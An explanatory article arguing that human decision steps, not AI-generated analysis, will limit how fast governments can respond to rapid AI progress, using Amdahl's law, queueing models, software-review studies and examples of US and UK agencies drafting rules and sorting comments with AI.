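# Human decision speed as a limit on AI-accelerated governance

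## The claim that human decisions, not analysis, will hold governments back

Human decision speed is a proposed limit on how quickly governments can respond to fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Proponents expect AI systems to soon produce policy analysis, draft rules and negotiating options much faster than legislators, officials and diplomats can read, debate and lawfully adopt them. The human steps would then limit the speed of the whole process, however good the AI becomes. Researchers who expect AI to speed up technology drastically have made this claim since at least 2024, and by 2026 it had also appeared in an international scientific report and in essays by the head of a leading AI company.

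Suppose, to illustrate the claim, that a transport agency in the United States wants a rule on driverless trucks. One afternoon an official asks an AI system for an analysis, and by evening she has fifty options, each with its costs, legal basis and likely objections. Even if the analysis is sound, the agency still has to choose an option, and its lawyers and political head have to agree to defend it. White House staff review the draft. The agency publishes it, trucking firms and road-safety groups comment, officials respond, and the White House reviews the final text. The rule takes effect two years after the official asked for the analysis.

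Two years is a fair middle figure for how long a federal rule takes. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, according to *Safety+Health* magazine. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* gives a median of 401 days from the first official notice to the final rule, not counting litigation. Drafting a rule in an afternoon is also close to real. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Gemini, Google's AI model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted to go from an idea to a text ready for White House review in 30 days. That target excludes the review itself, which took 50 days on average between 1994 and 2011, according to a report for the Administrative Conference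 of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work.

Every kind of public decision has similar later steps. A bill must pass committee and a vote, often in two chambers, before a head of state signs it. An agency must give notice of a proposed rule, hear the people it would bind, and publish a final rule with reasons that can hold up in court. A diplomat must get instructions from home, agree on a text with other states, and bring it back for ratification.

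Slow human decisions are worrying mainly because AI could change much faster than most things governments regulate. This could happen in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research speed up AI progress so sharply that years of advances take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems take over more of the work of designing and testing AI systems, giving a developer a larger and faster research workforce that builds better systems sooner. Software drives the loop in the near term because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The loop could break if computing power for experiments runs short or if some research tasks resist automation, and estimates of how fast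 AI progress could become vary widely.

### Where the argument comes from

People have long complained that law lags behind technology. The newer claim is that the lag could become unmanageable within a few years, and that better advice would not remove it. Lukas Finnveden made an early version of this claim in *Project Ideas* (January 2024), a list of research projects from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his view, governments barely keep up with technology as it is, and a thirtyfold speed-up would bring a century's worth of inventions in a few years. He wanted people to work out norms and procedures before that happened. For example, he suggested that the world call a constitutional convention of 1,000 people once AI reached some level of capability, with a first round that might last a year. That seems hard to fit into a period when years of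 progress happen in months, unless developers also slow down.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also at Forethought, gave the argument its best-known form in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They ask the reader to imagine all the changes of the century from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet submarine officer who opposed launching a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of it. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four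 hours, not much less than the 31 in this scenario, the course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The compressed century proves less than it seems to because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse explain, if everything ran ten times faster, including human thought, the same events would happen sooner and history would take the same course. They see the danger in "asymmetric acceleration", where technology speeds up but people's thinking, conversations and learning do not, and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. They therefore offer a second thought experiment, in which technology changes between 1925 and 2025 exactly as much as it did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual waking time. People would have less time to understand each new development and more pressure to act on it, and serious blunders would be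 more likely.

These two pictures show different obstacles. Short waking days leave people less time to think and talk, while the compressed century also leaves less calendar time, and so fewer elections. American voters chose a president 25 times between 1925 and 2025. If that century's changes had arrived by 1935 and elections had kept their usual dates, they would have chosen twice. More alert or better-advised officials would help with the shortage of thinking time but not with the missing elections. Neither picture is evidence that a speed-up will come. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for that separately, based on the growth of AI research effort.

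MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but they think the speed of human brains and the pace of institutional schedules would still limit good decision-making. They also think learning by trial and error over human lifetimes would be far too slow. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would not necessarily shorten that by much. Leaders also have to know enough beforehand to use the advice they get. Some may ignore advice they dislike, and procurement or data-privacy rules may keep others from using the best systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject the idea that governments can wait for well-behaved superintelligence and then ask it what to do, because some challenges will arrive before it does and some chances to deal with later ones will already have passed.

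People less interested in superintelligence soon raised similar worries. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which surveyed experts on European AI policy in successive rounds, most respondents expected AI development to outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within the next decade. One pointed out that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the monthly improvement of the best AI systems with the years that major legislation usually takes. It also gives an example of how a rule can be out of date by the time lawmakers finish it. Some regulators decide which developers must manage risks by how much computation went into training a model. Developers have since learned to improve results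 by using more computation when the model is answering, so a threshold that counts only training may miss some of the systems that regulators care about.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the same complaint in June 2026. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an "amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. This is a problem of latency, the time from when a decision is needed to when it takes effect. He also expects AI to send regulators so many new drug candidates that it will jam the approval system, which is a problem of throughput, the number of decisions an institution can settle in a given period. Amodei is an interested party, since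 his company would be subject to the laws he wants passed faster and its products would help to find the drugs.

The most prominent statement of this claim so far came from Chan and colleagues in September 2026. The more than twenty signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They reason that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare in advance and put those preparations into effect as evidence about benefits and risks comes in. In practice, governments would require AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated, so that officials can see an explosion starting, and would keep emergency plans and legal powers ready. Chan and colleagues are less fatalistic about institutions than MacAskill and Moorhouse, and recommend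 using AI in the policy process to shorten response times. They also allow that AI might surpass people in narrow fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time.

Christoph Winter, one of the lead signatories, had reached a similar position with Charlie Bullock. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* quotes a passage in which they advise making sure that governments can decide when the time comes, rather than basing policy on predictions of how AI will develop.

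### The argument in four premises

These writers state the argument in pieces. Put together, it looks like this:

1. AI makes policy analysis fast and abundant.
2. Binding decisions contain human steps that do not speed up along with the analysis.
3. Events will demand decisions sooner than those steps allow.
4. Governments cannot drop the steps without losing what makes a decision legitimate.

Therefore decisions will come late or lack legitimacy, unless somebody arranges something beforehand.

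A decision is legitimate, in the sense used here, if the people bound by it have reason to accept it because of how it was made and what it achieves. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mostly on the slow human steps and the fast events, and they defend their claim about legitimacy the least. Their argument needs that claim, because without it governments could keep up simply by skipping the slow steps. Amodei acknowledges in passing that legislation is often slow for good reasons, because governments hold grave powers and should rarely use them in haste. One respondent in *Governing rapid technological change* gave the more specific reason that democracies take time because they have to make sure all groups in society have had their say.

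The last clause of the conclusion also depends on foresight. Arranging something beforehand still requires the human steps, but legislators can debate a trigger or an emergency power before a crisis, provided they can foresee roughly what they will have to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many of the biggest developments of the last century were far from foreseeable in 1925, even for someone trying hard. Amodei reports the same difficulty from 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic held back from proposing detailed safety laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing AI development through legal speed limits, which would avoid some of this problem by giving the ordinary steps more time.

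### What would show each premise to be false

All four premises have to hold for the conclusion to follow, so it is worth saying what evidence would sink each of them.

The claim's easiest assumption to accept is that AI will make analysis fast and abundant, but even that could be wrong. An analysis may depend on facts that nobody has collected, such as crash data for a new kind of truck, which accumulate only as crashes happen, however fast AI can write. Correcting AI drafts could also take as long as writing them without AI. In the Transportation Department's demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one staff member told ProPublica that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. If agencies that adopt such tools do not get usable analysis any sooner, analysis is still holding them back.

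The claim that human steps stay slow would fail if most of the time between a proposal and a final rule went to technical work that AI can do, which is possible. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on an environmental-law blog, found the causes of delay unclear and listed technical difficulty, meaning data collection and the hard judgments that follow, alongside procedure. The clearest test would be an agency that hands its analysis to AI but keeps public comment and outside review as they are. If it then finished its rules several times faster, that would mean the human steps had been slow mostly because they depended on the analysis.

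Whether events will outrun those steps depends partly on AI and partly on the law. If an explosion never comes, or stalls for lack of computing power, governments would face the familiar lag and have some time to deal with it. Laws written in general terms might also cover new systems without any new decision. Recent work cited in the European survey disputes the truism that law cannot keep up, pointing to the AI Act and the EU's data-protection law, both of which avoid tying their duties to a particular technology. The premise also depends on what it means for an event to "demand" a decision. If a government can act a year late and repair the damage, it has no real deadline. The premise therefore needs cases in which waiting causes a loss that later action cannot undo, and it would fail if those cases proved rare.

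The premise about legitimacy would be false if people and courts regularly accepted government decisions made without the slow steps, and kept accepting them after the emergency had passed. It would also be in doubt if a much shorter process gave those affected the same chance to object and the same reasons for the outcome. Even then, a weaker version may survive, because some steps matter less to legitimacy than others. In the June 2025 version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite reports that slow schedules at the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, delayed the rollout of COVID vaccines despite efforts to speed them up, as an example of institutions lagging behind events. But if the agency could have met sooner and examined the same evidence, the delay did nothing for the legitimacy of the approval, and a government could cut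 such delays with little loss. So the premise only needs to cover enough of the steps in the two years between the Monday afternoon and the finished rule that what remains is still slower than events.

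## How much faster a decision gets when only the analysis speeds up

Suppose that ten of the driverless-truck rule's 24 months go to research, drafting and sorting public comments, which AI can do. The other 14 go to consultation, White House review, bargaining, sign-off and waiting. If AI makes the analysis a hundred times faster, the ten months shrink to about three days and the rule takes 14.1 months, so the whole process is only 1.7 times faster.

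Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that when a computer splits a calculation among many processors, the part that it cannot split limits the gain. The usual formula is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the overall speed-up, meaning the old total time divided by the new one. p is the share of the old time spent on the part that gets faster, here 10/24 or about 0.42, and s is how many times faster that part gets, here 100. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which for the truck rule is 24/14, or 1.71. Better AI therefore adds little after the first big improvement. Doing the analysis ten times faster makes the whole rulemaking 1.6 times faster, and doing it instantly makes it 1.71 times faster.

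If events ran ten times faster, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, the agency would have to finish the rule in 2.4 months to keep pace. With the analysis down to three days, it would still have to cut nearly 12 of the other 14 months.

These results depend on p, and the split of ten months to 14 is only an illustration. Good measurements are hard to find. A 2009 study of rulemaking by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that agencies did not track the resources each rule required, according to a letter by Representative Edolphus Towns (2009). If analysis took 90% of the time, making it instant would let agencies finish a rule ten times as fast, and the claim that human steps hold governments back would be much weaker. If analysis took a fifth of the time, they could finish at most 1.25 times as fast.

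The same formula is useful for checking official promises. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write its laws and "accelerate the issuance of legislation by up to 70%", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. Read literally, that means 1.7 times as fast, which AI could achieve by speeding up only analysis and drafting if those steps originally took at least 41% of the time. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* gives the aim as 70% less time, or 3.3 times as fast, which would require the steps that AI speeds up to have originally taken at least 70% of the time. Both figures describe the government's announced goal rather than a measured result.

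### Where the other fourteen months go

Some of the 14 months are fixed by law. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US agencies make rules, requires an agency to publish a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, with some exceptions, including one for "good cause" that agencies use in emergencies. The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period. The usual 60 days come from presidential orders. Bill Clinton asked agencies in 1993 for at least 60 days in most cases, in *Executive Order #12866*, and Barack Obama repeated the figure in an order published in the Federal Register (2011). Together, the comment period and the delay before the rule takes effect last about three months.

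White House review is different because the law sets a maximum length for it but no minimum. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules before agencies publish them, normally has 90 days for each review and can get 30 more. In the slowest year between 1994 and 2011, reviews averaged 62 days, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). The truck rule needs two reviews, one for the proposal and one for the final text, which take about 3.3 months in total at the usual 50 days each.

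That leaves 7.7 months for people to read, consult and bargain, and for papers to wait. The table's roughly even split between the two is a guess.

| Part of the 14 months | Months | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment period | 2 | Presidential orders: 60 days in most cases |
| Delay before the rule takes effect | 1 | Administrative Procedure Act: at least 30 days |
| Two White House reviews | 3.3 | How fast reviewers work, within a 90-day limit |
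| Reading, consultation and bargaining | 4 | How fast people understand and agree |
| Waiting for somebody to be free | 3.7 | How many other matters are in line |

The evidence on waiting is thin but consistent. A former state official, writing in Route Fifty's *I stopped being John Henry* (2026), recalls drafts that sat for two or three days at a time with reviewers who had four other priorities. For thirty years he assumed this was how the work moved, but he now blames the handoffs, not the people. In Agile Pain Relief's *Will AI Make the Federal Government More Efficient or Just More Busy?*, a consultant who has worked with Canadian federal departments says that work managers had already approved took 15 to 20 days of effort but spent another 75 to 90 days waiting for further management decisions. If that is typical, doing the work instantly would make the whole process only about 1.2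 times faster. But this is one consultant's anecdote, and he doesn't say how many cases it covers.

The time rules take varies far more than the legal minimums could explain. The 16 rules that the GAO examined closely took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In that sample, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, took about a year per rule, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took five and a half and the Food and Drug Administration seven, according to Towns. The commission, as an independent agency, did not have to send its rules to the White House, and officials at other agencies told the GAO that outside review adds time. But two reviews of 50 days each explain little more than three months of a gap of several years.

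Conflict probably explains more of the delay. The Cato Institute found that the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme, takes just over a year to complete its median rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates dangers at work, issued only four rules in the period that Cato studied, and they took an average of ten years from proposal to completion. Cato says the agency moves very deliberately because it expects industry to fight its rules. Some of the extra time presumably goes to collecting evidence that will survive a lawsuit, and AI might shorten that part. There also seems to be paperwork to save. Officials told GAO that the heaviest demands on their resources came from two older laws, one on the burden of government forms and one on the effects of rules on small businesses.

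The durations have not been falling either. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules finished in 2015 took 3.4 years, and those finished in 2016 before the report came out took 3.8, compared with a long-run average of 2.4. Major laws can take just as long. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

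Governments can shorten the human steps without AI. In October 2025, the White House's OIRA issued *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, which set a normal limit of 28 days for its reviews of rules that remove regulations, and 14 days when an agency wants to repeal a rule it considers plainly unlawful. If the truck rule qualified, two 28-day reviews would save about six weeks out of 24 months. The memo does not shorten comment periods, as Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) points out, but it urges agencies to skip them for some repeals. Faster review may not have been what agencies needed most, since E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reported that agencies were already missing their own deadlines and that courts were repeatedly blocking the administration's proposals.

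### How a slightly busier office becomes a much slower one

Amdahl's law treats one rule as if it moved through the system alone. Real offices handle many matters at once, and AI will probably send them more. ProPublica's notes from the Transportation Department show why. Zerzan, its general counsel, told colleagues that they didn't need a very good rule, only one that was good enough, and added, "We're flooding the zone." So it matters how many decisions an office can settle in a year (its throughput) as well as how long each one takes (its latency), and one can improve while the other gets worse.

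A simple model of a queue shows how. Let m be the number of matters that an office can settle in a year when it is always busy, and a the number that arrive. The average time from a matter's arrival to its decision, in years, is:

W = 1 / (m − a)

Suppose the office can settle 20 matters a year and 16 arrive. Then W is 1/4, so a matter takes three months on average. If 19 arrive, W is 1, and a matter takes a year on average. Arrivals have risen by less than a fifth, but the average wait has quadrupled and the average number of pending matters has risen from four to 19. By the usual measure of output, the office is still doing better, because in the long run it settles 19 matters a year instead of 16.

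The office spends about 18 days on each matter in both cases, and the rest of the time the matter waits in line. The difference is that the office now has less spare capacity. With room for four extra matters a year, it can clear the backlog from a busy spell fairly soon, but with room for only one, the backlog lasts for years and the next busy spell adds to it.

Losing staff also slows decisions, because an office can settle fewer matters. The Transportation Department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump returned to office, according to ProPublica. If an office in the model lost the same 7% of its capacity, it could settle 18.6 matters a year instead of 20. With 16 matters arriving each year, the average time would rise from three months to 4.6.

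The formula rests on strong assumptions. Matters arrive at random, independently of each other. The time each one needs also varies at random, with many short cases and a few very long ones. One decision-maker takes matters in order from a single line and never turns any away. But real offices put urgent matters first, reject weak proposals and bundle similar ones. If matters arrived at even intervals and each took exactly 18 days, none would have to wait if fewer than 20 came in a year.

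The formula also gives a long-run average. An office that went from 16 arrivals a year to 19 would take many years to build up the full backlog, and an intelligence explosion might be over by then. An office that gets more matters than it can settle is more relevant to fast AI progress. The formula doesn't apply there, because the backlog keeps growing. If 40 matters a year reached the office that can settle 20, about 20 would be left over after the first year, and a new matter would wait a year or more.

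Bundling decisions may be the best defence. San Francisco worked with Stanford University researchers on an AI tool that searched nearly 16 million words of city law for reports that officials must write. The tool found 528 requirements and the city marked 140 for elimination, according to the Cato Institute, which notes that such reform still depends on human approval. The office in the model would need seven years to decide on the 140 one at a time, but if it could put them all to one vote, they would count as a single matter. Bundling works here because the reports are similar and few people would miss them. It would be harder to bundle 140 disputes about truck safety.

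### What happened when programmers got faster

Nobody has yet measured how AI affects the speed of rulemaking, but there is good evidence from software, where people adopted AI early and writing is also only one of several steps. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about equally active a year earlier, before AI tools of that kind were common, and compared the two afterwards.

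The gains shrank at every step between writing code and publishing a program. With all three generations of tools, from autocompletion to agents that work unsupervised, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that other people can use. The researchers attribute this to the human work that each step still needs, such as reviewing changes and deciding what goes into a release.

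Demirer and colleagues also estimated how well extra AI output can replace that human work, a quantity economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review, and above one, a lot of code can make up for little review. Their estimate was 0.25, so extra code helps little without more review. The economist Charles Jones calculated a similar limit for a whole economy. If AI fully automates tasks that account for a fifth of spending, output rises to at most 1.25 times its earlier level, which is the same formula as the ceiling in Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues show that with an elasticity as low as theirs, the ceiling is lower still.

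The study is strong evidence that large gains in drafting can produce only a small gain in finished work, but it doesn't carry over directly to government. It measures throughput, the number of releases in a given period, and doesn't measure how much sooner any one release came out. It covers only public projects, and its figure for releases comes only from developers who had already published some. A count of releases also misses any improvement in what each one contains. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of AI and that their numbers may not apply elsewhere. But a programmer can often publish a program without anyone's approval, while an agency can't publish a rule that way, which would make the loss between drafting and finishing larger in government.

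Another loss came after the releases. New apps became more common on major app marketplaces, but people did not use new apps more in total. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users needed time to find them. An agency that issued many more rules might have the same problem, since firms have to read rules before they can obey them.

### Whether AI could shorten the human steps too

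The calculation so far has held all 14 human months fixed, but AI could shorten some of them. It could summarise drafts for reviewers and warn them of conflicts with other agencies' rules. It could let lawyers, economists and political staff review a text at the same time instead of one after another, and keep their edits consistent. It could also suggest compromises that the parties would otherwise have taken months to find.

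The best targets are the 3.7 months of waiting and the four months of reading and bargaining. Running reviews side by side removes handoffs, though it causes problems when one reviewer changes a text that others have already approved. Some bargaining could also move into the 60-day public comment period, but officials would need to know quickly what the comments say. According to Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, the British government's Consult tool sifts and summarises public responses, although people still have to check the result. A similar approach needs no AI. In its memo, OIRA asks agencies that are removing rules to fold any consultation with states and tribes into the ordinary comment and review process.

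White House review, which takes 3.3 months, is harder to speed up. AI can make the reading faster, but only while officials can still properly check what they sign. Much of the rest is negotiation between departments that want different things. AI can propose a deal within minutes, but somebody with authority in each department still has to accept it.

If AI did all of this well and halved these 11 months, the truck rule would take 8.6 months, making the process 2.8 times as fast as before. The Transportation Department's own target of 30 days to produce a text ready for White House review gives nearly the same result. With two average reviews, a 60-day comment period, 30 days to answer the comments and the 30-day delay before the rule takes effect, the total is 250 days, just over eight months. That total includes no time for waiting or for disagreement that lasts longer than the review.

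AI can speed up governing, and finishing a rule in eight months instead of 24 would be a real improvement, but it is still far from tenfold. Even if AI eliminated all 11 months, the three months set by law and three days of analysis would remain, and the rule would be only 7.7 times faster. Those three months exist to give people time, so faster work cannot shorten them. To go further, a president would have to shorten the 60 days for comment or Congress would have to change the 30-day delay, and both would be decisions about how much time the public should get.

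## Whether officials can review what AI writes

The official who asked about driverless trucks had fifty options by evening. If each is 2,000 words long, she has 100,000 words to read, about as many as in a long federal rule. Adults read English non-fiction at roughly 240 words a minute, so she needs about seven hours. Large commercial AI models typically write 50 to 200 tokens a second, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes all fifty options in 22 minutes, about 19 times faster than she can read them. Her agency could also run ten copies of the model at once and produce 70 hours of reading in the same 22 minutes.

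Seven hours of reading adds little to a process that takes 24 months, but the official also has the harder job of understanding the option she picks well enough to defend it. Trucking firms will ask why the agency preferred it to the alternatives, and a court can strike down a rule that it finds arbitrary. Ascher (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that judges often comb through rules for factual and logical errors.

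Verifying the text takes even longer. Suppose every 200 words contain one claim that could be wrong, such as a crash rate, a cost or a reading of a statute. If she takes ten minutes to trace each of the 500 claims to its source, checking them all takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks, even if every claim turns out to be correct.

She could check a random sample of 50 claims in a little over eight hours. If 25 of the 500 are wrong, she has a 93% chance of finding at least one. But if only five are wrong, she has a 59% chance of finding none, and one of those five might be the reading of the statute on which the whole rule depends. So she can use a sample to learn that the AI makes many errors, but not to show that a particular document is free of serious ones. She would do better to narrow the fifty options to three and check only those, which takes about five and a half hours, though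 she might discard the best option after only a glance.

Ten lawyers could split up the verification and trace all 500 claims in about a day. Understanding the rule can't be split up the same way, because whoever defends it has to know how its parts fit together. One careful official with some help can therefore review one AI-written rule without adding much to the 24 months. Review would be harder if an agency took up Zerzan's idea of "flooding the zone" and sent the same people many more rules.

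### What reviewers did when their work doubled

Software companies have already run into this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check before the changes go into the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and uses logs of who used AI tools and when.

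The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. By the end, people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and a reviewer wrote a comment on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Together, the figures imply that the number of pull requests that nobody commented on roughly quadrupled.

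However, the company merged nearly as large a share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the worry that thin review lets bad work through. Perhaps much of the old reviewing caught few problems, so the company could safely drop it.

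He and colleagues are more cautious. They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss outages, unreported defects, and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company decided which changes to label as AI-written, and it may have used AI for the safer ones. It was also an unusually favourable setting, with many new projects and no limit on AI spending.

Reviewing AI-written code doesn't seem to be any quicker than reviewing other code. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge and drew about 9% more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. He and colleagues found no extra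 rounds, so the studies disagree about where the effort goes. But both suggest that people who do review AI's work put more effort into it, which leaves them less time to review the rest.

Public software projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests had detectable traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

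Reviewers may also scrutinize the wrong changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted changes without explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The opposite was true of changes that people wrote without AI.

Programmers can often undo a bad change in minutes. An agency that regrets a rule usually has to go through another rulemaking, and by then firms may have bought equipment to comply with it. Mistakes in rules also surface slowly, often in a lawsuit years later. The flat revert rate therefore offers governments little reassurance. But a federal rule goes through more people before it is issued than a line of code does, so one silent approval does less damage.

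### Why officials might approve too easily

Rubber-stamping means giving formal approval without real examination. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice even when other evidence suggests that it is wrong. More time would help an official who rubber-stamps a document she distrusts because forty more are waiting. It might not help one who spends a whole day on an AI analysis and still trusts it over the crash reports that contradict it.

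Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments, described in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, including when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants.

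They did find a different problem, which they call selective adherence. In the second experiment, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest this had made them more alert.

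These results are reassuring, but the test was easy. Each participant judged a single prediction, with the contrary evidence in plain view and no other work waiting. The official with fifty options would have to look for contrary evidence.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded from the research on such oversight that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. The requirement can then do harm by making a flawed tool look safe. Green proposes that agencies present the public with evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt a tool.

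Green could be right even if officials don't especially trust machines. Either a heavy workload or the way a tool asks for their approval may be enough to keep them from reviewing its output properly.

### Governments that already use AI to draft and sort

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, pitched a tool called SweetREX to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The software goes through an agency's regulations section by section, recommends which to delete, and drafts the documents for repealing them. Staff respond to its recommendations in a spreadsheet.

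The reviewer instructions in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of internal documents made public through freedom-of-information requests, make elimination "the default case". Under these instructions, a reviewer is expected to write about three or four sentences of reasons to keep a section that the tool marked for deletion, but only about one to delete a section that the tool would keep. A tired reviewer who accepts every suggestion will therefore delete every section the tool marks.

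According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments by 93%, from about 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the 36-hour estimate was "wildly incorrect", because such reviews often took weeks even for rules that the department was trying to finish quickly. Thirty-six hours would leave 1.3 seconds for each of 100,000 comments. If the comments averaged 100 words, one person would need 17 working weeks just to read them.

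DOGE promised that agency staff would make all the decisions, but Public Citizen says the plan leaves human oversight or approval "at the agency's discretion". It is unclear whether HUD has written or repealed any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

The Transportation Department's plan has gone further. At the December 2025 demonstration, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, according to an attendee who spoke to ProPublica. Neither this claim nor Zerzan's expectation of 20 minutes per draft includes the time staff would spend checking. Three attendees said the presenter showed little concern about invented facts, since staff would catch them. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". Justin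 Ubert, a technology official at the department, told a conference that many people see humans as a "choke point" and predicted that they would end up monitoring exchanges between AI systems.

By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. It was also short of people to check such drafts because it had lost staff, including more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the same contradiction across the administration, which is cutting staff while trying to repeal many regulations. Mike Horton, the department's former acting head of AI, compared its plan to write rules with AI to having a high-school intern write them.

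*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the department was also using AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses an AI tool to classify comments as supporting or opposing a proposed rule. Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made this way, because the law requires agencies to reason through their decisions and people generally can't see how current AI systems reach their conclusions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a similar concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

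In 2025 the British government tested its AI tool Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. It then used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. It reported that the AI sorted them in about two hours and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. This was much less time than people would need to read every response, but checking still took about eleven times as long as sorting. The experts spent an average of about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read most of them.

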